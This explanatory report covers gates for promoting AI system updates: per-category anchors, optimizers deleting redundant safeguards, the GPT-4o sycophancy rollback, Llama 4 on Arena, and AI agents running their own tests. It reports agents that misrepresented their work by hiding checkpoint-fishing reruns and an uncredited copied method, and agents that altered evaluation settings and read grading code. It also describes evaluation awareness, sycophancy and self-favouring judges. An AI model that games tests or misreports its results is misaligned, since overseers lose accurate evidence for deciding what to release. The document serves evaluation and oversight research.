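SGM, PACE and REUSE all judge a candidate by its average score, which can rise while the system loses an important ability. Suppose a test has 200 programming tasks and 200 harmful requests that the system should refuse. The incumbent solves 60% of the tasks and refuses 95% of the requests. The candidate solves 90% and refuses 75%. Its average is five points higher, although it complies with five times as many harmful requests.

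A significance test on the overall score can promote a candidate that has become worse in one category. If the candidate passes 60 programming tasks that the incumbent failed, fails 40 refusal tasks that the incumbent passed, and matches it on everything else, it wins 60 of the 100 tasks on which the two models differ. A candidate no better than the incumbent would do that well only about 3% of the time, so this one passes the sign test. A larger test would promote it even more reliably, because its average score really is higher.

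In SAGE, the gate by Wang and colleagues, a loss can count λ times as much as a win, so a candidate must win more than λ/(1 + λ) of the discordant items. With λ = 2, it must win more than two thirds, so the candidate above would fail. SAGE's cap on newly failed tasks offers less protection because it pools all categories. If refusals make up 5% of what the incumbent gets right, a candidate could fail every one of them and stay within a 5% cap.

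### TAME

Hamm and Zhang proposed TAME to check each category separately. The name stands for four things that a developer has to choose:

- the *tolerance* η, the largest fall allowed in any category;
- the *anchor* a_c, the score from which the gate measures a fall in category c;
- the *margin* τ, the smallest gain in the average that justifies a promotion;
- the *evaluation data*, either one fixed set of tasks or new tasks for each decision.

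Write ŝ_c(A) and ŝ_c(B) for the measured scores of the incumbent A and the candidate B in category c. TAME promotes B if

average of ŝ_c(B) − average of ŝ_c(A) ≥ τ, and

ŝ_c(B) ≥ a_c − η in every category c.

The anchor can be the incumbent's score, the starting version's score, or the *record*, the best score any version in use has had in that category.

### How small losses add up

When the anchor is the incumbent, it falls with every loss in performance. Each promotion may lower performance in a category by up to η, so k promotions can lower it by up to kη. A series of simplifications can weaken Stockfish in the same way under its non-regression bounds. Hamm and Zhang give an example in which losses accumulate even though every measurement is exact.

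Suppose the two categories are refusal and programming, the tolerance is 2 points, and the margin is half a point. Refusal starts at 50% and programming at 10%. Six changes raise refusal to 80%. Each of the next 25 proposals lowers refusal by 1.9 points, which is within the tolerance, and raises programming by 3.5 points. The average therefore rises by 0.8 points each time, which exceeds the margin.

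| Anchor | Harmful changes promoted, of 25 | Refusal at the end | Programming at the end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 25 | 32.5% | 97.5% | 65.0% |
| Start | 16 | 49.6% | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Record | 1 | 78.1% | 13.5% | 45.8% |

With the incumbent anchor, every change passes because each one lowers refusal by less than 2 points. The start anchor keeps refusal at or above 48%, and the record anchor keeps it at or above 78%. The record anchor also blocks most of the improvement in programming, so it is worth using only if refusal matters much more than programming.

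Measured scores contain errors, but if each is within ε of the true score, the start anchor guarantees that no category ever falls more than η + 2ε below its starting level, however many promotions follow. Suppose the starting model's true refusal rate is 80% but is measured at 75%, and a candidate's true rate is 68% but is measured at 73%. With a tolerance η of 2 points, the candidate passes despite a true loss of 12 points, which is the tolerance plus two 5-point errors. The record anchor gives the same guarantee relative to the best level reached.

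*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) showed the same problem in a simulation of medical software. The software was scored on the share of sick patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the score that fell alternated from one update to the next. When a gate with a 5-point tolerance compared each update only with the last approved version, both scores fell well below their starting levels. Comparing each update with every earlier approved version prevented this.

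Feng and colleagues also simulated updates that improved the software for a while and then alternately worsened and improved it. When they compared updates only with the initial version, performance swung widely, because software that has improved a lot can lose most of its gain and still beat the initial version. This is the main argument for a record anchor.

American regulation uses a start anchor in one place, the review of changes to medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to a device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each, according to the agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). If the manufacturer later makes a new 510(k) submission, it has to compare the device with the version cleared before any changes under the plan (RAPS, 2024). This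 comparison can reveal an accumulated loss, but it happens only when there is a new submission.

### Why the margin prevents cycles

The average doesn't need its own anchor if the margin is larger than the measurement error. Suppose the measured gain is always within 1 point of the true gain, and the margin is 1.5 points. Then every promotion raises the true average by at least half a point. The system can't return to a version it has replaced, because that version has a lower average. If the average starts at 60%, there can be at most 80 promotions.

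Without a margin, two equally good versions can keep replacing each other whenever the gate draws new tasks, since luck decides which one looks better. Hamm and Zhang tested this with a language model whose prompt was already good, so few real improvements remained. Without a margin, 54 of 120 promotions brought no gain on separate test questions, and in 7 of 10 runs the average score fell at some point by more than 2 points. A margin of one standard error prevented such falls in all 10 runs. It led to a third as many promotions and about the same final gain (3.4 points instead of 3.7). Doubling the margin reduced the gain to 1.3 points.

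### Categories lost along the way

To test the anchors, Hamm and Zhang had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer six categories of mathematics question with one shared prompt. In each of 50 rounds, the same model rewrote the prompt using some of its failures. They tested every promoted prompt on 500 other questions per category and counted a category as lost if its score fell more than 20 points below its starting value. All the gates except keep-if-better had a margin of two standard errors, and those with an anchor had a 5-point tolerance.

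| Gate | Promotions per run | Gain in the average, points | Runs that lost a category at some point | Runs with a category lost at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 9.7 | 44 | 7 of 15 | 0 |
| Margin only | 5.1 | 40 | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| Incumbent anchor | 4.1 | 34 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Start anchor | 5.2 | 37 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Record anchor | 3.6 | 34 | 0 of 15 | 0 |

Without an anchor, 13 of 30 runs lost a category, and in all 13 the average was above its starting value when the loss appeared. In one run, the first promotion raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later rewrites repaired every loss, probably because a broken category offers the most room for improvement. A developer who releases only the final prompt could therefore ignore these losses, but if users had received every promoted prompt, they would have had a damaged one for 1 to 21 of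 the 50 rounds, and a test at the end would not have shown the damage.

Losses this frequent may be unusual, because Hamm and Zhang deliberately chose question types that conflict. Of 100 trial rewrites, 66 raised the average while lowering some category by more than 5 points. The runs were also too short to distinguish the incumbent anchor from the start anchor, since losses have little chance to add up over four or five promotions.

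In simulations with 300 decisions per run, the anchors do produce different results. In three simulated problems with strong conflict between categories, the incumbent anchor had lost a category in 5% to 15% of runs after 100 decisions, and in 20% to 58% after 300. The start and record anchors lost a category in at most 1% of runs. A developer could also keep the incumbent anchor and allow no measured loss. That protected the categories about as well as a start anchor with a 5-point tolerance, but the system improved less in all six settings that Hamm and Zhang compared.

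### The price of a guarantee

Anchors reject some changes that would have raised the average. In the language-model runs, the gain was about 6 points smaller with the start anchor than with keep-if-better, and about 10 points smaller with the record anchor. In the simulations with strong conflict, the start anchor reduced the gain by 13 to 20 points. Anchors did not reduce the gain when changes that helped one category never hurt another.

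The formal guarantee also requires far more test data than these gates used. With six categories, 100 tasks in each and 300 decisions, it ensures only that no category will fall by more than 54 points. It also requires a margin of about 19 points, and gates with that margin made only one promotion in 18,000 simulated runs. With 20,000 tasks per category, the limit on the loss drops to 8 points. When conflict was moderate, the start anchor then achieved 86% of the gain possible with exact measurements. But each decision takes 240,000 task evaluations, because both versions have to attempt every task.

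The margin formula is conservative. In simulations with 1,200 or 5,000 tasks per category, half the required margin still produced no false promotions. The gates in the language-model experiment used much smaller margins, so the theorems don't cover their success in protecting categories.

Developers can save some of this data by reusing one hidden test set, as in REUSE.

### Safeguards that cover for one another

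A gate with a record anchor can still promote a system that has lost a safeguard. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents with several written safeguards against the same harm. If one safeguard is enough to prevent the harm, deleting another hardly changes the agent's behaviour, so the deletion doesn't cause the gate to reject the system.

In So and colleagues' main environment, an agent operates apps for a user and has notes containing login details. Some tasks are traps in which the notes include another person's working password. The four safeguards are labels saying whom each login belongs to, a rule to use a noted login only if it matches the user's own, a check of the account after logging in, and a general instruction to use only the user's logins. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, So and colleagues measured how often it misused a login under each of the 16 possible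 combinations of safeguards. With no safeguards, the agent misused a login in 69% of the traps. The labels alone or the matching rule alone reduced this to less than 1%, the general instruction alone to 17%, and the account check alone to 42%.

So and colleagues then ran 411 improvement loops in this environment and a second one, using ten gates. Most loops proposed deleting one safeguard in each of eight rounds, to see which deletions the gate would accept. Each decision normally used 40 tasks, about four of them traps. Deletions that kept misuse at or below 5% caused new misuse in 1.6% of traps, so four traps would reveal such a deletion about 6% of the time.

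The table gives the results of six loops per gate. *Depth* is the smallest number of further deletions that would push misuse above 5%. The last column shows the results when So and colleagues gave the final instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

| Gate | Loops in which misuse exceeded 5% | Average final depth | Misuse by the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
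| Also no new misuse in the traps drawn | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Also a separate check of 120 trap runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Also safe with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Sign test on task success | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |
| No changes (original instructions) | – | 2 | 0% |

The gate with 120 trap runs kept misuse low for DeepSeek, but a single deletion would have made five of its six final systems fail. DeepSeek could rely on either the labels or the matching rule, so it did not need both. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the labels, which made them essential for that model.

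The sign test did best here because deleting a safeguard brought little real benefit, and the test rejects most changes of that kind. It can fail when a safeguard lowers task success. In the second environment, the agent deletes old entries from a computer system, and one rule makes it ask the owner first. So and colleagues had some owners never reply, which made this rule lower task success by 15 points. The sign test kept all six systems safe with 20 tasks per decision, but all six became unsafe with 40, because the larger test was better at detecting that deleting the rule raised task success.

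These experiments don't show how often ordinary optimizers remove safeguards, because most of the loops proposed deletions by design. The harm after switching models was also specific to weak models. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks. Systems that were still safe under DeepSeek showed little extra misuse with either of two stronger models.

Three runs of the prompt optimizer GEPA give a more natural example. GEPA kept the safety rules word for word, but in two runs it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still caused no harm. Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one rewritten version and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. These counts are small, but the changes were outside the text that a reviewer would normally treat as safety rules.

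As Hamm and Zhang acknowledge, TAME would also miss the loss of a redundant safeguard, even with a separate category for login misuse, because that category's score would barely change. Developers can prevent some of these losses by not letting the loop edit safety text, but when So and colleagues tried this, one system added a tip elsewhere that discouraged account checks. Developers can also test each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time. In the second environment, this kept every system safe, but task success was 35 points lower than under keep-if-better. Any gate that tests only current behaviour needs a new safety test when the underlying model changes, because its earlier results may have depended on safeguards that only the old model followed.

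## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it flattered people. The update had done well in the company's automated evaluations, and the users who tried it before its release liked it. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

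### Training and testing the update

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of *reward signals* rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

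Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. Even without interacting, each change could have added a little sycophancy unnoticed, because OpenAI had no release test for it.

The company put the combined model through four kinds of check:

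| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, also questions about suicide or health | No reason to block |
| Expert testing | How the model feels to people who know the intended behaviour | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |

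Only the safety evaluations could automatically block a release. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the winner, known internally as HH, and came back to it more often each day than to the others. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much, and three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

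In OpenAI's own account, the warning was vaguer. Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers worried more about tone and style. If the employees are right, the company had received a specific objection. Either way, it had to choose between good numbers and the testers' judgement. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

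### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

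The problem became clear within two days of the release, partly because users could describe what was wrong and posted the absurd answers publicly. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits can't record that an answer was pleasant but absurd.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A gate that only compared HH's sycophancy with GG's would therefore have used a poor standard. Comparing HH with a fixed earlier version, as in TAME, or setting an absolute limit on sycophancy would have been safer.

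Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases don't establish how much any one version contributed, but they suggest how much harm a bad promotion can do at this scale.

### A stricter significance level would not have helped

OpenAI's accounts don't include the size of the A/B test. Suppose users cast 100,000 side-by-side votes and preferred HH in 52% of them. The standard error is 0.16 percentage points, so the lead over 50% is more than twelve standard errors. HH would pass a gate with a 5% limit, which requires about 50.3% of the votes, and one with a limit of one in a million, which requires about 50.8%.

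Users probably did prefer HH in such comparisons. The test measures approval, V = W + F, where W is how well a model's answers serve its users and F is the extra approval it earns by flattery. If a candidate lowers W by one point and raises F by three, V rises by two. Collecting more votes makes the estimate of that two-point rise more precise but doesn't reveal the one-point loss.

Choosing among several versions makes this worse. If W and F vary independently and equally among the candidates, half of the winner's true lead in V comes from flattery. A larger test would not remove this bias, just as playing more games doesn't remove Stockfish's bias towards its opening book.

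The A/B test was also poor independent evidence because thumbs ratings had served as a reward in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them even in new conversations, where it could not have memorized the answers, so a test that counts them can mainly confirm that the training worked.

A much smaller test of sycophancy might have been enough. Suppose HH gave in to users' mistaken claims seven percentage points more often than an acceptable earlier version, and the two versions behaved differently on a fifth of the test prompts. With 400 prompts, the difference would be about three times its standard error. The size of the real difference is unknown, but users noticed it within hours, so it was probably not subtle. Such a test was also feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own.

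It is less clear whether a longer A/B test would have helped. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change would help only if people tire of flattery. Some did, but when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, other users complained that they had lost a friend. Heavy use isn't a reliable sign of benefit either. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more.

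### The promised changes

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release. This would apply even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's judgement, and even if the A/B results were good. The company also said that it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its description of intended behaviour, which already discouraged sycophancy;
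- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

Giving testers' doubts formal weight is the most important of these promises and the hardest to apply. Experienced testers can find something slightly wrong with almost any model, so letting every doubt block a release would stop many good updates. One workable compromise is to turn the doubt into a test. The testers who disliked HH could have written a few hundred prompts like the ones where its answers bothered them, and other people could have compared the two versions' answers without knowing which was which.

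### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The public website Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) ranks models by approval too. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like Elo.

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed it was the model Meta had just released, but the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the public version, which ranked below several older models.

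Meta had called the entry experimental, but it advertised the entry's score of 1417 in its announcement of the public models, which Willison also quotes. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

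In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on the main site shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. A developer could test variants privately and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

The researchers and the operators disagree about how much this raises a score. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Arena replied, correctly, that the gap is within the margin of error, which was about 21 points for each score. But a developer who publishes the best of several scores exploits this error. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

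Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report inconsistent gains from it, about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from only ten in another. These gains imply standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points in the variants' scores. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes and no ties, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models would score about 14 points too high. Ties would reduce this excess somewhat.

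But the scores of real variants differ by more than luck. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors. Arena argues that any gain beyond luck must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is right if "better" means better at winning votes. Llama 4's experimental version was better in that sense, and collecting more votes would not have removed its advantage.

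Arena's rule changes mainly address luck. Arena had said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 Arena has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. Singh and colleagues had wanted more, including publishing every variant's score and limiting the number of variants tested at a time, for example to three. Willison complained that the operators' first response did not address developers choosing their best score.

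Arena has since added measures other than preference. Its *Product Changelog* lists a July 2026 ranking that accounts for factual accuracy and an October index of agents' unauthorized actions, false attributions and deceptive reports. Neither specifically measures flattery. Arena has also added a ranking by automated judges trained on the site's votes, and those judges will probably favor flattery if the voters do.

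### Measuring sycophancy before release

Voters somewhat prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded 12,759 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the user had made a claim. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. Some of this is harmless, because a model should agree with a correct claim. But the gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships. In another dataset, with annotators from five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so whether a preference test rewards flattery depends on who votes and what they are asked to judge.

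Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only *inappropriate agreement*, the failure to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Their automated grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 examples. A gate could use this measure, but a model that disputed every claim would get a perfect score, so the gate would also have to test whether the model accepts valid claims.

Measured sycophancy also depends on the test conditions. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven points across 14 models. A test that sends single questions to a model with no memory would not detect this increase. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

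Different sycophancy tests can also give conflicting results for the same candidate. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three open models at successive stages of training. The table shows the change in each sycophancy score, in percentage points, from the stage where the model learns from example answers to the final version.

| Model | Abandons correct answers under pressure | Agrees with the user's opinions | Protects the user's self-image |
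|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | −10.8 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| OLMo 3 | +7.4 | +13.9 | +2.9 |
| Tülu 3 | −5.2 | +8.7 | −0.5 |

The final Tülu 3 was less sycophantic than the earlier version on the test of correct answers but more sycophantic on the test of opinions, so the result of a gate that used only one test would have depended on which test it was. A developer who cares about both kinds of sycophancy needs a separate limit for each, as in TAME.

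The earlier versions were already about as sycophantic as the final ones on average, so Yang and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences is probably not the main cause. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because OpenAI added the thumbs signal to a model that had already been trained on human preferences. But it means that removing the signal would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

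The tests also have flaws. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval, the test of correct answers that Yang and colleagues used, varies the timing and strength of the user's objection together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The paper also cites findings that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers often rely on automated judges they have never checked against human judgments.

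OpenAI has since developed a way to test candidates on ordinary conversations, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The candidate answers messages from past ChatGPT conversations, and researchers count how often it misbehaves. After the release, they compare this predicted rate with the real one. OpenAI says they used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In 11 cases, the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, and the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports that the researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they saw any data from real use.

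This method could detect a sudden rise in flattery if the researchers measure flattery or notice it while checking the answers for new problems. But the users in those conversations were responding to an older model, so the simulation can't show how they would behave after weeks of praise from the new one.

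## When an AI runs and reports its own tests

People ran the tests on GPT-4o and decided to release it. In automated research, one AI system may build the candidate, run the experiments and write the report that the promotion decision depends on. The statistics so far assume that the scores are reported honestly and that the system can't affect the test.

### InnovationEval

In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an AI can carry out a whole research project. Owen and Bye write that agents had to invent a new method of post-training (the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text) that beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

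Epoch gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and left out gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%.

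The agents' reports made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely mentioned the older methods behind them. Owen and Bye write that the reports weren't directly untrue, and that it is unclear how far the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent.

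The exaggerated novelty doesn't matter for promotion, since a copied improvement is as useful as an original one. The reruns are a bigger problem because of the winner's curse. If scores from identical training runs have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the best of sixteen will be about 2 points too high on average.

Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, which it didn't mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch gave it the paper.

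The 15% figure is a poor guide to what AI can do now, because InnovationEval has covered only one task and both companies have since released stronger models. Owen and Bye note that progress has been exceptionally fast. The misleading reports matter more for promotion than the 15% does, because a more capable agent can also produce a more convincing report.

### Why a larger test doesn't help

Noise shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but bias doesn't. If b is the bias and σ/√n the standard error on n tasks, the typical error of a measured gain is

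√(b² + σ²/n),

which never falls below b.

The table shows how a 2-point bias in the candidate's favour affects a gate with a 5% limit. The candidate and the incumbent disagree on 15% of tasks, as in the first example of a paired comparison. They are equally good in every column except the last.

| Tasks | Standard error, points | Chance of promotion, honest score | Chance of promotion, 2-point bias | Same bias, candidate truly 1 point worse |
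|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.7 | 5% | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 5% | 98% | 57% |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 5% | over 99.9% | 98% |

With a biased score, collecting more data makes a false promotion more likely, because the gate detects the bias as reliably as a real gain. Testers who know the bias is at most 2 points can add 2 points to the required gain. On 5,000 tasks, the candidate would then need a measured gain of 2.9 points instead of 0.9. A candidate with a real gain of 2 points and an unbiased score would pass only 5% of the time.

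Only a difference in bias matters. If the same flaw adds 2 points to both versions' scores, it cancels out in a paired comparison.

### Altered tests and models that recognize them

In July 2026, five OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). Either action would undermine a promotion test. If the settings change between the incumbent's test and the candidate's, the difference in their scores includes the effect of the new settings. An agent that has read the grading code can build a candidate that satisfies the grader without doing the task better. The testers don't know the size of either bias, so they can't correct for it by raising the required gain.

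A model can also bias a test without touching it, by behaving differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. This is called *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. Such signs alone don't show that its scores were wrong, since a model may know it is in a test and behave as usual. The bias in a comparison is

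(candidate's score in tests − its score in use) − (incumbent's score in tests − its score in use).

An experiment on two Anthropic models suggests how large this can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test that offered a chance to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
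|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, so promoting it on this measure would have been right. But announcing the benchmark doubled its apparent improvement. If Fable 5.2 had cheated as often as Fable 5.1 without the announcement, but still only 7% of the time with it, the announced test would have shown a large improvement even though the model cheated just as often when the test was unannounced. The experiment used a single, obviously artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

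### Judges that prefer their own answers

When a language model grades answers, it can introduce bias by favoring its own text. This bias is hard to measure because the judge's own text may actually be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. One solution is to compare how different judges rate the same answer.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined how models rank answers to medical questions when one of the answers is their own. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to something in the text.

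The preference can extend to related models, though it isn't universal. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had large models judge the work of smaller ones from three families, and compared how often each judge preferred its own family with how often the other judges did:

| Judge's family | Extra win rate for its own family, points |
|---|---|
| Gemma | +3.8 |
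| Llama | +2.6 |
| Qwen | −2.8 |

A bias of 3.8 points is enough to produce a wrong result in a fairly small test. If a judge with this bias compared a Gemma candidate with an equally good incumbent from another family, the candidate would have about an even chance of passing a test at the 5% significance level after 470 comparisons, and a 95% chance after 1,900.

In most promotion tests, the candidate and the incumbent belong to the same family, so a judge's preference for that family largely cancels out. The risk of bias is greatest when the judge is closer to one version than to the other, for example when a developer upgrades the judge to the candidate itself. An incumbent judging its own successor would instead favor itself and might reject real improvements.

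### Hidden tests and limited feedback

One common safeguard is to keep the test tasks away from whoever builds the candidate. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test examples. They learned their scores on three to five benchmarks, but another benchmark stayed hidden throughout. They also had to describe each method before seeing any results, so they could not change the explanation afterwards.

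In all ten cases, the highest-scoring method for each kind of bad behaviour also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is good evidence that the gains were real, although it doesn't show that their reported sizes were right. Each winner was the best of about 150 methods, so its score is likely to be too high (the winner's curse), as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so they used a separate set of simulated conversations for the final check.

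Hidden tasks of the same kind as the visible ones may not be enough. In Anthropic's April project on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, some methods exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data and also scored well on the harder hidden tasks, which had the same patterns. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. When they took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and tested them on mathematics and coding, one worked on both and the other only on mathematics.

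Wen and colleagues let the agents submit as often as they liked and see every score. The agents used the scores to select lucky runs and to learn about the hidden answers. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still gamed the test.

That supports giving the builder as little feedback as possible, but it only indirectly supports telling it nothing except whether each candidate was promoted, as REUSE does, because Wen and colleagues limited how many scores the agents saw, not how much each score revealed. Less information may also slow the research. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement instead of 23.3%, though each figure comes from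 a single run.

A separate evaluator can still run too weak a test. Chen and colleagues' evaluator judged that a method had damaged the model's general abilities, and rejected it, only if the 95% intervals for the model's scores before and after training didn't overlap. On a 200-prompt test of following instructions, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. A paired comparison, which matches the results before and after training on each prompt, would probably have caught the larger losses. If those results differed on a fifth of the prompts, a 10-point loss would be more than three times its standard error.

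### A judge from another lineage

A judge unrelated to the candidate should be less likely to favour it, and the studies of self-preference support this. But those studies looked at how judges rank answers, so they don't show how many promotion decisions an outside judge would change. A judge with a different brand name may also still favour the candidate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a finding that judges favour models that behave similarly to themselves, and other work linking self-preference to how probable the judge finds the text. Developers can check a judge on tasks with verifiable answers, where they can tell whether it prefers correct answers or familiar ones.

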